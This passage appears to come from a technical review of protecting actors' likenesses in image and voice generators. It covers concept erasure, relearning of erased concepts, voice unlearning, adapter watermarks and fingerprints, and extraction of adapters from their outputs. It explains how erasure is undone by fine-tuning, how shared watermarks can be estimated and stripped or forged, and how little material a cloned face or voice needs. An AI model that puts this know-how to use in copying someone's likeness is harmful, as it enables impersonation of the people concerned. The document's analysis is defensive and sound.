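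Training with an adapter instead of DreamBooth gave a similar result, with Co-Erasing's score rising to 0.40 and SHACE's to 0.18. SHACE's score held at 0.14 after 600 steps of DreamBooth. On a second set of adversarial prompts, some methods' scores fell after the dog training, including ESD's, which went from 0.47 to 0.24, so further training can also disrupt an attack.

The concept erased in this table is a gun. Li, Xiong and colleagues also erased nudity and Van Gogh's style, but no individual's face. For nudity, adversarial success rose from 0.12 to 0.77 against Co-Erasing and from 0.14 to 0.26 against SHACE. Their detector counted bare feet, bellies and armpits as nudity, so some of these failures would be harmless. For Van Gogh's style, adversarial success stayed at 0.20 against Co-Erasing and rose from 0.10 to 0.20 against SHACE.

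Another version of the experiment replaced the dog with a person, still with the gun erased. SHACE then ended at 0.18 and ResAlign at 0.22, down from 0.36 before the training, so most of SHACE's advantage disappeared. A licensor needs a test that erases one actor and then trains the model on another. Training on a new face probably changes the parts of the network that draw faces more than training on a dog does, and this could bring back the erased actor's likeness or suppress it further.

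### Stable attention heads

Li, Xiong and colleagues trace the return of the gun to parts of the network called attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Some heads barely change when people fine-tune the model, whatever they train it on.

To find these stable heads, they fine-tuned the original model on five unrelated subjects and compared each head's output before and after. They first checked whether the output still varied in the same directions. If U₀ and U hold the r main directions before and after training, the similarity is

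‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are all at right angles. They also checked whether the output kept the same size. A head ranked highly if it did well on both counts throughout every training run.

After erased models were fine-tuned, the outputs of the stable heads were closer to the original model's than those of other heads were. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning keeps reusing the stable heads and pulls them back towards their old behaviour, which undoes any part of the erasure stored in them. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so that erasure has to change other weights instead.

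The closeness alone is weak evidence, since the stable heads may have moved less during erasure. The ablation is a better test, because Li, Xiong and colleagues changed only which heads they froze. The columns are the same as in the previous table.

| Frozen heads | Ordinary prompts, before and after | Adversarial prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00, 0.34 | 0.04, 0.44 |
| 20 most stable | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.18 |
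| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0.00, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.16 |
| 50 most stable | 0.06, 0.06 | 0.20, 0.22 |
| 30 at random | 0.02, 0.04 | 0.34, 0.42 |
| 30 least stable | 0.00, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.38 |

Freezing heads clearly helps. With none frozen, the erasure was strongest before the dog training and collapsed after it. But freezing the 30 least stable heads also helped, even though it left the erasure free to change all the stable ones. Under the paper's explanation, the gun should then have come back quickly. Adversarial success rose by only 0.10, compared with 0.40 when no heads were frozen, and success with ordinary prompts hardly recovered.

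The choice of stable heads seems to explain the initial strength of SHACE's erasure better than its persistence. Much of the persistence could come from limiting how much of the network the erasure is allowed to change. If so, a developer could skip the search for stable heads, which SHACE otherwise requires for each new base model.

### Relearning on purpose

Someone who wants to restore an erased concept will train on pictures of it. Li, Liu and colleagues did this with Van Gogh's style. They erased the style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, kept the resulting weights fixed, and trained a new adapter on Van Gogh-style images that the original model had generated.

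After 100 training steps, the Van Gogh style was back in most of the models. With CeFlune, the share of images without a detectable Van Gogh style fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to 0% after 100. ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. AdvUnlearn was the exception, falling only from 92% to 72.5%. The test was lenient because it counted the style as present if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top ten predictions, but the unerased model also scored 0% on it.

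AdvUnlearn's erasure probably lasted because the method changes the text encoder, while the new adapter changed only the image network. If so, its resistance depends on the attacker not changing the encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues observe that easy restoration may be useful when the requirement to erase a concept changes. An actor who renews her licence might agree, but she would want to decide for herself whether her likeness is restored.

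No existing method guarantees that a model can't relearn an erased face. Li, Xiong and colleagues say this about SHACE and weight-editing methods generally, and Farashah and colleagues leave the attack outside TEA's scope. Even perfect erasure would only make the model like one that had never seen the actor, and people who make face adapters routinely teach such models new faces. To do better, a developer would have to make the model bad at learning this one face but still good at learning others, even when an attacker can choose the pictures, the training method and how long to train.

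An attacker may not even need to train the model to recover the actor's likeness. If the developer released the model before erasing the actor, the old version is still in circulation, as the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 is. Erasure from released weights helps most when nobody outside the developer has the earlier file, and with licensees who aren't trying to restore the actor. SHACE's results suggest that contracts with these licensees should require repeating the erasure tests after every round of further training.

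### Making a speech model stop imitating someone

Voice poses a different problem because instant cloning needs only a reference clip, even if the model has never learned the speaker. Removing the actor's recordings from the model's training data would achieve little, since it could still copy her from an audiobook clip.

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), which describes itself as the first study of the problem for this kind of speech model, therefore defines unlearning by what the model does with a clip. The developer divides speakers into a group to forget and a group to retain. The model should still read the text in the speaker's voice when given a clip of a retained speaker, but read it in a different voice when given a clip of a forgotten one.

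The replacement voice must also not be traceable to the actor. If the model only raised her pitch, a user could lower it again with ordinary audio software and recover her voice. Any other fixed disguise could also identify her, since people could learn to recognise it as hers.

Retraining a model for each request is expensive, and according to *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026), it works only for speakers in the training set. Most working actors would not be in that set. The paper's system, TruS, avoids retraining by adjusting the model's internal signals during generation. This suppresses the features that identify the speaker while keeping others, such as rhythm and emotion. The paper reports that TruS works whether or not the speaker was in the training data.

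TruS has the same limitation as CARE. It does not change the weights, so a user with the files can leave out the adjustment. It controls access to the voice more than it makes the model forget it. TruS would probably not satisfy a contract that requires the licensee to delete the actor's voice, though it may be what she needs from a hosted service that clones any clip its users upload.

Such a service would also have to keep some record of her voice to recognise it, even though it is supposed to forget her. It could also block the wrong person. In the Lovo case, Judge Oetken worried about a newcomer who happened to sound like Paul Lehrman. If Lehrman opted out of a cloning service, the service might not let that newcomer clone their own voice.

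### Deleting the adapter

The licensee can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping the likeness in a separate adapter. The adapted weights are W₀ + αBA, and deleting B and A leaves exactly W₀, the base model before the actor was added. Deleting the adapter does not degrade other faces, and stable heads cannot drift back to the likeness because the base model never contained it. The licensee can also unload the adapter during a strike and reload it afterwards, whereas an erased model would have to relearn the actor.

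This works only if the base model has not learned the actor from other sources, which is likely for a little-known performer and unlikely for a star. The licensee also must not have merged the adapter into the base model and kept only the result, because her likeness is then stored in the same matrices as everything else. If the licensee did merge it, going back to an untouched copy of the base model is safer than trying to erase her likeness, provided that nothing they still need was trained on top of the merged model.

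If the licensee trained another model on pictures or recordings made with the adapter, that model may still reproduce the actor after the adapter is removed. A licence can forbid such training, and can require the licensee to use one adapter per performer and to list every model trained on the outputs. These terms take little effort to meet at the start of a production but are hard to meet at the end.

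Erasure is then needed only when the likeness is in the base model itself. A star in that position needs the licensed adapter deleted and her likeness erased from the base model. Erasure will be less reliable than deletion, and the licensee may not have the authority to do it, since the company that trained the base model usually has no contract with her.

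## LoRA-Key and other watermarks for likeness adapters

A licensee can certify that it has deleted an actor's adapter and still keep a copy. If the copy leaks, or the licensee goes on using it, the first sign may be a picture online that the actor never approved. A watermark could help her find out which copy of the adapter made the picture.

### What a match proves

Suppose the actor gives each licensee an adapter with a different hidden mark, and a bank's advert then shows her face with a film studio's mark in it. The match is evidence that the studio's copy generated the face, but it doesn't show who ran that copy, which could be the studio, a former contractor or a stranger who downloaded a leak. It also doesn't show that anyone generated the picture outside the licence. The studio may have made it legitimately for the film's poster, and the bank may have copied it from there. Lee and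 Cho (2026) make a similar point about ownership in *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking*, where they say that detecting a mark is a statistical decision and does not by itself prove who owns anything.

A licensor can learn more by issuing a new mark for each project. If a studio's files for a film and its sequel have different marks, a new scene in the sequel with the first film's mark is hard to explain innocently. The mark gives the licensor some evidence of a picture's purpose, which the picture alone doesn't provide. It won't catch a studio that uses a project's own file to make an advert the licence doesn't allow.

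The mark also has to be hard for the licensee to leave out. *Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (Duan, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes marks that developers put into a model's training data, its sampling procedure (the steps that turn noise into a picture) or its weights. A hosted service can use any of these, or stamp each picture after generating it. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user with released weights can turn off such stamping by deleting one line of code. A mark for a released adapter therefore belongs in the adapter's weights.

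### How LoRA-Key marks an adapter

*LoRA-Key* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the watermark in a separate small adapter, trained in two stages. The watermark's owner can add this adapter to any other adapter before release.

Generators like Stable Diffusion build a picture in a compressed form, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. In the first stage, Wang and colleagues train a pair of networks on ordinary photographs. The first network turns a 48-bit message into a faint pattern and adds it to a photograph's latent, and the second reads the message back from the decoded picture. During this training, they damage the pictures with compression, noise and cropping so that the second network learns to recover the message from damaged pictures.

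The second stage teaches the generator to produce the pattern unaided. Let z be the latent of a training picture and r the pattern for the owner's message. After adding noise to both z and z + r, they minimise

L_wm = ‖ε_key(z + r) − ε_base(z)‖²

where ε_base is the original model's prediction of the noise and ε_key is the prediction with the watermark adapter attached. Suppose one entry of z is 0.50, the pattern adds 0.02 and the noise adds 0.30. The original model sees 0.80, predicts noise of 0.30 and is left with 0.50. The adapted model sees 0.82, and the training pushes it to predict 0.30 as well, which leaves 0.52. It has learned to treat the pattern as part of the picture, and it goes on producing the pattern when it starts from pure noise.

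Training for the mark alone could distort what the pictures show, so a second loss compares the content of each marked picture with the original. Each loss has a gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. Wang and colleagues remove the part of the watermark's gradient that lies along the content gradient, using the same projection that AdaVD uses to erase a celebrity. If the watermark's gradient is (2, 1) and the content gradient is (0, 4), the result is (2, 0), so the watermark's update no longer moves the weights along the content gradient.

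The owner then adds the watermark adapter to the likeness adapter, as with any two adapters. Training the mark takes 4.82 hours, and attaching it takes about two minutes. The owner has to merge the two adapters into one file, because a licensee who received them separately could load only the likeness adapter. To check a suspicious picture, the owner runs the private reader on it and counts how many of the 48 bits match the registered message.

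The watermark did little visible harm to the images. For adapters that reproduce a particular subject, FID (lower is better) rose from 17.53 to 18.72. Wang and colleagues also watermarked a realistic portrait adapter from a public model-sharing site and read 97.12% of the watermark's bits correctly. Like the LoRAShield paper, though, theirs does not report whether the face still looked like the same person.

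### AuthenLoRA and marks for each licensee

*AuthenLoRA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the watermark and the adapter's ordinary content together. It replaces the usual correction BA with BSA, where S is a diagonal r × r matrix. A small network calculates the diagonal entries from the message. Each entry strengthens or weakens one of the adapter's r components, so different messages give slightly different adapters.

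Wang and colleagues compare how long the two methods take for a creator who publishes many adapters. Marking ten adapters took 5.10 hours with LoRA-Key and 153.70 hours with AuthenLoRA, which has to train each one from the start. An actor, however, usually has one face and several licensees. LoRA-Key needs a new watermark adapter for every new message, and each takes nearly five hours to train. AuthenLoRA needs about 15 hours once, after which the owner can calculate S for any number of licensees without retraining. On these figures, AuthenLoRA takes less total time once there are four licensees, each with a different message.

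Its disadvantage is the file size it needs. AuthenLoRA read 98.85% of bits correctly at rank 320, where the file is 413 megabytes. At rank 64, the file shrank to 83 megabytes and accuracy fell to 94.84%. At rank 32, accuracy was 58.27% and the detector found no marks. The voice adapters in *Alania-2* have rank 32, so if speech models behave similarly, a mark of this kind would not work in them. LoRA-Key did work with a rank-32 adapter, at 95.18%, but its mark has rank 64, and the combined file has to hold both.

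### Pruning, merging and further training

The table gives bit accuracy on pictures that nobody has compressed or cropped. Pruning means setting the smallest weights to zero.

| Change | LoRA-Key | AuthenLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.23% | 98.85% |
| Merging with other adapters | 94.44% with five adapters | Above 90% with five style adapters |
| Running on various base models | 90.67% to 93.99% | 93.24% to 99.33% |
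| Pruning 70% of the weights | No result | 95% |
| Training the marked adapter further | No result | No result |

The merging results are encouraging, and so are AuthenLoRA's pruning results. Pruning more than 70% of the weights quickly ruined the adapter's pictures, so a thief has little reason to prune that heavily. Storing the weights at much lower precision hardly affected the watermark.

Wang and colleagues tested the marked adapter, unchanged, on base models that other people had fine-tuned, and they describe the results as robustness to downstream fine-tuning. The test is useful, but it doesn't cover a licensee who trains the adapter itself on new pictures. Shi and colleagues don't test this either. Wang and colleagues list pruning among the attacks they consider but give no result for it.

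A licensee may train an adapter further for reasons unrelated to the mark, such as adding a costume. The two papers do not establish whether the mark would remain after this training.

### Comparing marked adapters with each other

LoRA-Key saves time by using one mark on many adapters, but this may also be its main weakness. If an agency marks the adapters of all its performers with the same watermark adapter, every file contains the same mark and a different likeness. Averaging n files leaves the mark at full size. If the likenesses have nothing in common, what remains of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to about a fifth with 25 files. Anyone who collected enough files could estimate the mark, then subtract it from an adapter or add it to one of their own.

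Real face adapters have things in common, since they all change how a model draws faces. The average would contain some of what they share, and subtracting it could damage the likeness. Wang and colleagues did not test how well the comparison would work, but one of their results suggests some reason for concern. With the projection step, the mark barely overlaps with other adapters, which is why it interferes so little with the pictures. Removing it might therefore do the likeness little harm.

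A watermark gives less protection to an adapter that was public before its owner marked it, because the difference between the old and new files is exactly the mark.

Licensee fingerprints avoid the shared mark but have a related problem, because two licensees of the same actor hold the same likeness with different marks. They can compare their files to see where the marks differ, and average the files to blend the marks. Shi and colleagues merged their adapters with unrelated styles and with random weights, but not with a second copy of the same adapter. Some codes are designed to survive such collusion, but they need longer messages. AuthenLoRA can carry 100 bits, but its accuracy on distorted pictures then falls from 95.25% to 88.37%.

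### How many bits have to match

An unmarked picture will match some of the bits by luck. If each bit is a fair coin toss, the chance of at least k matches out of 48 is

P(M ≥ k) = Σ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, summed from i = k to 48

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. With a threshold of 40 matches, an unmarked picture passes about 1.7 times in a million. A licensor with many licensees has to compare the picture with every fingerprint, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. The last column below multiplies the single chance by 10,000, which gives an upper limit.

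| Matches required | One fingerprint | Any of 10,000 fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.7 in a million | 1.7% |
| 41 | 0.3 in a million | 0.3% |
| 45 | 0.00007 in a million | 0.00007% |

A 1.7% chance of accusing an innocent licensee is too high for evidence that might end up in court. LoRA-Key and AuthenLoRA both use a limit of one false match in a million, which requires 41 matching bits for a single fingerprint. To keep the same standard across 10,000 fingerprints, the licensor would need 45 matching bits, or 93.75%. LoRA-Key averages 98.23%, well above that threshold, but reaches only 90.67% on the base model Realistic Vision. That is between 43 and 44 matching bits, which is enough to detect a known mark but not to identify one licensee among 10,000.

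Few actors have 10,000 licensees. For an actor with 20, a threshold of 41 leaves about a six-in-a-million chance of a false match. Checking more pictures also produces more false matches. At a threshold of 40, someone who checks a million unrelated pictures against one fingerprint should expect one or two.

A method can also detect its watermark but fail to identify the licensee. Lee and Cho report that ZoDiac, which marks a picture's initial noise instead of the weights, detected its mark in 98.2% of cases. But it identified the right key among 64 only 3.1% of the time, little better than guessing. Other methods did well at both, so a licensor should ask for the identification rate as well as the detection rate.

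The coin-toss assumption also needs checking. Shi and colleagues tested several watermark readers on 500 unmarked pictures and counted a false alarm unless the reader returned all zeros or all ones. Three established methods raised a false alarm on every picture. The test is harsh because returning some message is very different from returning a particular licensee's. But a reader that finds similar messages in many unmarked pictures would repeatedly produce false matches for any licensee whose fingerprint resembled those messages.

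AuthenLoRA trains its reader to return zeros for unmarked pictures, which cut false alarms to 1.15%. With such a reader, unmarked pictures are most likely to falsely match fingerprints made up mostly of zeros, so a licensor can avoid issuing those. With any reader, the licensor should measure false matches on real unmarked portraits before relying on the formula.

### Marks that fade with training

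Rebuffi and colleagues trained watermarks into two image generators, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece. They then trained an ordinary adapter for each generator on 50 unmarked pictures of one kind of object. After 2,500 steps of gentle training, bit accuracy was 0.82 for the diffusion model and 0.76 for the autoregressive model. With more aggressive training, it was 0.70 and 0.65, respectively.

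In a 48-bit message, 0.82 is about 39 matching bits and 0.76 is about 36, so the average picture from either model would miss the threshold of 40. But Rebuffi and colleagues used 64 bits, and a longer message tolerates a larger share of errors. With 64 bits, a threshold of 51 matching bits keeps the false positive rate just under one in a million. The diffusion model's average picture has about 52 matching bits and barely passes, while the other model's has about 49 and fails.

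A licensor who has found several pictures from the same source can get stronger evidence by pooling their bits. Ten pictures with 48 bits each give 480 bits. At an accuracy of 0.76, she would expect about 365 matches, while coin tosses would give about 240 and hardly ever more than 300. Pooling relies even more heavily on the coin-toss assumption, because any mistake the reader makes consistently on unmarked pictures would add up across all ten.

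Rebuffi and colleagues also put marks into the decoder. Training an adapter for the generator left these marks intact because it doesn't change the decoder. But anyone can replace a marked decoder with an unmarked one if a compatible version is public. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the generator when an unmarked decoder is available, and the decoder when people are likely to keep updating the generator.

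Lee and Cho conjecture more generally that a mark's survival depends less on how many weights later training changes than on whether it changes the ones that produce the mark. This would explain why marked adapters do well in merging tests, since adding a second adapter changes the sum of the corrections but not the marked weights.

In AuthenLoRA, the same matrices hold both the likeness and the mark, so training the marked adapter further will almost certainly change the weights that carry the mark. Neither paper tests whether the mark survives this, and Lee and Cho's conjecture suggests it is the test the mark is most likely to fail. Until someone tests this, a licensor who relies on a fingerprint should forbid further training, or do the training herself and check the mark again before returning the file.

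### Cert-LAS and guaranteed detection

Some marks survive in weights that later training changes, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three marks placed in such weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned the marked models on celebrity faces for 2,000 steps and measured how often they could still detect each mark, with false alarms held to one in a million. Detection of WatermarkDM fell to 13.7% by step 400 and to zero by step 800. At the end of training, detection was still 98.4% for SleeperMark, which keeps its signal apart from the concepts the model learns, and 100% for their own method, Cert-LAS.

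Watermarks withstand ordinary training more easily than deliberate removal. Qi and colleagues found that a carefully chosen change to the weights could noticeably weaken detection of a SleeperMark watermark at one-thirtieth the size of the random change needed for the same effect. Cert-LAS aims to guarantee detection after any small enough change to the weights.

In Cert-LAS, Qi and colleagues mark a model by training it to make pictures that look right to people but lead a private classifier to a chosen wrong answer. The classifier is a copy of the original model, used to decide, for example, whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. To check a suspect model, an examiner makes many copies of it, adds random noise to the weights of each, and counts how often the classifier gives the chosen wrong answer. The examiner does the same with an unmarked model, then uses a statistical test to see whether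 the suspect's score is significantly higher. Qi and colleagues also add this kind of noise during training, with more of it in the layers that fine-tuning tends to change most.

The guarantee comes from the noise. Suppose that at least a share P of the noisy copies give the planted answer in at least a share s of their pictures. In its simplest form, at the standard noise level, the guarantee says that the mark stays detectable after any change of size R, relative to the noise, for which

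s Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − R) > τ

Here τ is the score the test requires, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 0.95, P = 0.99 and τ = 0.6, the left side is about 0.86 for R = 1, so no change of that size can defeat the test, however cleverly chosen. For R = 2, the left side is just under 0.6, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the mark may still be there.

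In tests with deliberate changes, Cert-LAS still detected its watermark 96.5% of the time at the largest change tested, where the detection rates of both competing methods had fallen to zero. Without noise during the check, Cert-LAS failed even at the smallest change.

The check requires the suspect model's weights, but an actor will usually have only a picture. Paul Lehrman had a podcast episode, so a check like this would have helped him only after a court had made Lovo hand over its model. Qi and colleagues also tested the method on a complete base model, not an adapter. The method detects only whether one particular mark is present, so a licensor who wanted to tell licensees apart would have to train a separate version for each.

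### Marks in the photographs

An actor can also watermark her photographs before anyone trains on them, in the hope that the mark will appear in the resulting model's pictures. This could help people like Francheska Pujols, who supplied pictures but never licensed a model. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared four such methods on a set of celebrity faces, using four kinds of fine-tuning in two versions each.

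| Method | Detection accuracy after adapter training | Range over all eight set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionShield | 99% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |
| WatermarkDM | 93.8% to 96.9% | 90.6% to 98.4% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 40% to 46% | 20% to 92% |
| SIREN | 54.1% to 55.0% | 53.8% to 55.8% |

The benchmark treats SIREN's results as equivalent to guessing. The choice of method evidently matters far more than the general idea of marking training pictures, and an actor who picked DIAGNOSIS would have protection that depended on how the other side trained its model. WatermarkDM does well in this benchmark because the training pictures carry the mark, so the model learns it during training. It does badly in the Cert-LAS tests because the model starts with the mark, and training on clean pictures gradually removes it.

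Fine-tuning lasted only 50 steps, so the results may not hold for someone who trains much longer. DiffusionShield kept its accuracy when only some of the training pictures had marks, as would happen if somebody mixed an actor's official portraits with pictures from elsewhere. But the benchmark also tested a removal method designed for these marks, which removed them completely from the photographs before training without making the fine-tuning any worse.

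### Marks in voices

All of these experiments used images, and the results may not carry over to voices. Many speech models first generate a compact description of the sound, which a separate network called a vocoder turns into audio. A user could remove a mark in the vocoder by swapping the vocoder, as with a mark in an image decoder. A mark in the voice adapter would have to survive that swap, as well as common edits to recordings, such as cutting them into clips, compressing them, and adding background music.

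An instant clone has no adapter to mark. If the service doesn't watermark its audio, the actor has to rely, as in the Lovo case, on a mark in her own recordings that survives cloning. The results with celebrity faces suggest that this can work for some marks and fail entirely for others. A mark that survives MP3 compression may not survive cloning.

### Removal and false accusations

Someone can try to remove a mark by altering the pictures instead of the adapter. AuthenLoRA's mark withstood compression and blurring well. When Shi and colleagues had another image generator partly repaint the pictures, bit accuracy was 93.42% with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model they had trained their adapters on, and 86.39% with version 2.1, where detection fell to 78.15%. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a picture wasn't made with the adapter.

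Licensees worry more about forgery. Someone who learns a studio's mark, by comparing files or from a leak of the owner's tools, can put it into pictures the studio had nothing to do with. LoRA-Key and AuthenLoRA both rely on a reader the owner keeps private, and an attacker who obtained it could also test removal attempts until one worked.

The licensor could also forge evidence, because she holds the unmarked adapter and every licensee's fingerprint and could use them to generate an incriminating picture. An accused studio would certainly say so. It would help if an independent party assigned the fingerprints, delivered the marked files and ran the reader in a dispute. The licensor would then never hold a copy with the studio's mark, and the studio would find a match much harder to explain away. Qi and colleagues give a similar role to a trusted verification authority.

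## StolenLoRA and rebuilding a likeness from outputs

A watermark in an adapter can help trace a leaked copy of the file. An attacker can perform extraction without a leaked copy by training a new adapter on the licensed adapter's outputs. The new adapter does not inherit any restriction in the original weights.

### How StolenLoRA copied image classifiers

In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) tested extraction on adapters that recognise pictures but cannot generate them. Each adapter specialised a general image classifier for one task, such as telling bird species apart. The attacker knew the category names and could send pictures to the classifier and read its answers, but had neither the weights nor the training data.

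The attacker used a language model to write descriptions for each category and an image generator to turn them into pictures. The attacker then used the classifier's answers to these pictures to train their own adapter. A refined version saved queries by submitting only pictures that were difficult for the copy to classify. Each attack was limited to 10,000 queries.

Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the copy's accuracy divided by the original's. On indoor scenes, for example, the original scored 85.52% and the copy 82.61%, for a success rate of 96.60%. The table shows the better of the two versions for each task.

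| Task | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.54% | 56.92% |
| Everyday objects | 94.53% | 68.82% |
| Indoor scenes | 96.60% | 76.09% |
| Food | 88.47% | 48.90% |
| Flowers | 95.01% | 61.99% |

The paper's abstract implies that the 96.60% held even when the attacker's base model differed from the victim's, but the best reported result for that case is 76.09%.

Wang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the provider trains two adapters that are both accurate but differ as much as possible in the probabilities they give, then answers each query with one of them at random. On birds, with the same base model, this cut the accuracy of an older attack from 70.90% to 20.78%. The refined version of StolenLoRA lost only 9.63%, because it handles inconsistent answers better.

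### Why a likeness is easier to copy

StolenLoRA assumes a realistic level of access for a hosted likeness model, since anyone with an account can collect outputs and download a public base model. Its success rates do not apply to likeness models, because they measure how often a copied model classifies a bird correctly, and no equivalent score exists for a face or a voice.

The defence also transfers poorly to likeness models. Two adapters of the same actor could hinder copying only if they differed in how they depicted her, and then at least one would be a poor likeness.

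Each answer from a classifier also carries very little information. An answer that only names one of 200 bird species carries at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so ten thousand answers come to less than 10 kilobytes. Using only the names, the simpler version of StolenLoRA still produced a copy with 67.00% accuracy on birds, compared with 75.35% when it had access to the classifier's probabilities.

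A single uncompressed colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786 kilobytes. Much of that describes the background, but it also includes the face, in the same form that people use to train face adapters. Someone copying a likeness model can therefore train on its pictures directly, rather than infer what the model has learned from thousands of indirect answers.

In *LoRAShield*, Chen and colleagues concede that a strong attacker could train a new adapter on pictures from the protected one. They say they aim to make misuse harder, and casual or large-scale misuse impractical. But their edit deliberately leaves the adapter able to produce harmless pictures of the person, which are all an attacker needs to train a copy. An edit that better preserves the adapter's legitimate use therefore also supplies better training material.

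Their own Trump adapter came from another adapter's pictures, so the method is hardly exotic.

*Alania-2* gives a more thorough example for speech. It describes a small single-voice model trained on about 1,790 hours of speech that a model about 300 times larger had generated in that voice. The small model is almost as intelligible as the larger one, with a word error rate of 1.05% against 0.92%. It needed so much speech because its training started from random weights. Someone who starts from a model that can already clone voices needs far less.

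### How much material a copy needs

According to *DLADiff* (Jia, Miao and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning an image generator on a face takes three to five pictures. Zero-shot methods need only one picture, which they pass through a face-recognition network. They then feed the result to the generator, without training anything.

In Jia and colleagues' tests on celebrity portraits, fine-tuning on unprotected pictures gave an average face similarity of 0.58. InstantID, a zero-shot method, scored about 0.61, even on pictures protected against fine-tuning. The comparison probably favors InstantID, because it relies on the same kind of face-recognition network that does the scoring. Still, one good picture is evidently enough to reproduce much of a person's likeness.

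The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) advertises voice cloning from three seconds of speech. The developers released the models under a permissive licence, so anyone can clone a voice on their own computer, where no provider can ask whose it is.

Longer recordings give closer copies, although studies disagree about where the improvement stops:

- In *RSE-TTS* (2026), average similarity across 30 speakers rose from 0.378 with 3 seconds of speech to 0.518 with 12 and 0.569 with 24. The model also received a summary of the voice computed from the full 24 seconds, so the 3-second figure may be generous.
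- In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), similarity fell sharply below 2 seconds and hardly improved after 4.
- Listeners in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated similarity at 3.87 with 2 seconds and 4.03 with 8.
- *Alania-2*'s instant clones improved from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds, then broke down with longer clips.

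These scores come from different models and measures, so they can't be compared directly. In every case, the useful amount of speech was under half a minute. Training an adapter on one to five minutes of speech gives a better result. In a test with four speakers, *Alania-2*'s trained clones averaged 0.770 and its instant clones 0.651.

Some models can also copy a voice from a poor recording. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports similarity of about 76% from noisy recordings and 74% from echoing ones. *Alania-2* did worse, skipping 29% to 49% of words when the background noise was fairly loud. A phone recording of a theatre performance may now be enough for some models but not others.

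### The cheapest of three routes

Someone who wants forbidden material in an actor's likeness can break the restriction on the licensed model. They can also rebuild the likeness from the model's outputs, or build it from public photographs and recordings. If the costs of these routes are b, r and p, the restriction protects the actor only up to

min(b, r, p)

A stronger restriction raises b but does not change r or p. The table applies this to a film star and an unknown voice actor, using invented hours of work.

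| Case | Break (b) | Rebuild (r) | Public material (p) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film star | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Film star, stronger restriction | 200 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown voice actor | 20 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Unknown voice actor, outputs hard to collect | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| The same, with a stronger restriction | 200 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Even an unbreakable restriction on the licensed model would not protect the star from strangers, because they can build her likeness from the hours of interviews online. That protection has to come from the law and from platforms that remove what strangers make.

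For the unknown actor, the licensed model may be the only convenient source of her voice. Restricting it can make a real difference, but only if its outputs are also hard to collect. They might be for a voice used to read test results to hospital patients over the phone. The audiobook actor's outputs are easy to collect once the first book is on sale, so r and p are nearly equal and both are low. A voice actor who posts a demo reel to find work has already given up much of this protection.

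The argument is about determined attackers. Many people will use a downloaded adapter as they find it and give up if it blocks their request. A restriction stops this casual misuse, which Chen and colleagues have in mind, however easy the other routes are. But once one person rebuilds the likeness and shares the new adapter, others only have to download it.

The routes also differ in quality. An attacker who needs a convincing performance in an unusual style might find public recordings inadequate and go back to breaking the restriction. So b matters somewhat more than it does in the formula, particularly where the licensed model can do things the actor never did in public.

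### Query limits and identity checks

A provider could defend against StolenLoRA by limiting how much each user generates, because few honest customers of a bird classifier need 10,000 answers. But a limit of four portraits or twenty seconds of speech would make most likeness services useless. The audiobook app could work with a tight limit, though this achieves little while the publisher is selling the audiobook, which contains the same voice.

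Cloning services can check whose voice a customer uploads. Before *Alania-2* trains an adapter, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud within 15 minutes, and the system compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 speakers, it rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of readings by somebody else. The service also refuses to synthesise any sentence currently in use for a check, so a customer cannot pass with a clone made on the service.

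This makes rebuilding a voice harder on that service, but its instant clones require only a statement that the speaker has agreed, and a downloadable model doesn't require even that. The checks help with r and p only to the extent that good cloning stays on hosted services.

### Photographs that spoil training

Another defence is to alter the pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. The alteration, called a perturbation, has to be nearly invisible. A typical limit is a change of 12 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

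Anti-DreamBooth (2023) established the basic method for this work. It trains a stand-in for the attacker's model, changes the pictures to increase the stand-in's errors, and repeats both steps. MetaCloak (2024) also applies random transformations to the pictures during this process, so that the protection can survive changes such as compression.

DLADiff added a second perturbation to the one that interferes with fine-tuning. The second counters zero-shot copying by changing a face-recognition network's output. Against fine-tuning, DLADiff lowered face similarity from 0.580 to 0.096 on one set of celebrity portraits, compared with 0.452 for Anti-DreamBooth. On a second set, the gap was much smaller, with 0.263 for DLADiff and 0.300 for Anti-DreamBooth. Against zero-shot copying with InstantID, DLADiff brought similarity below 0.06 on both sets, while the older methods left it above 0.6.

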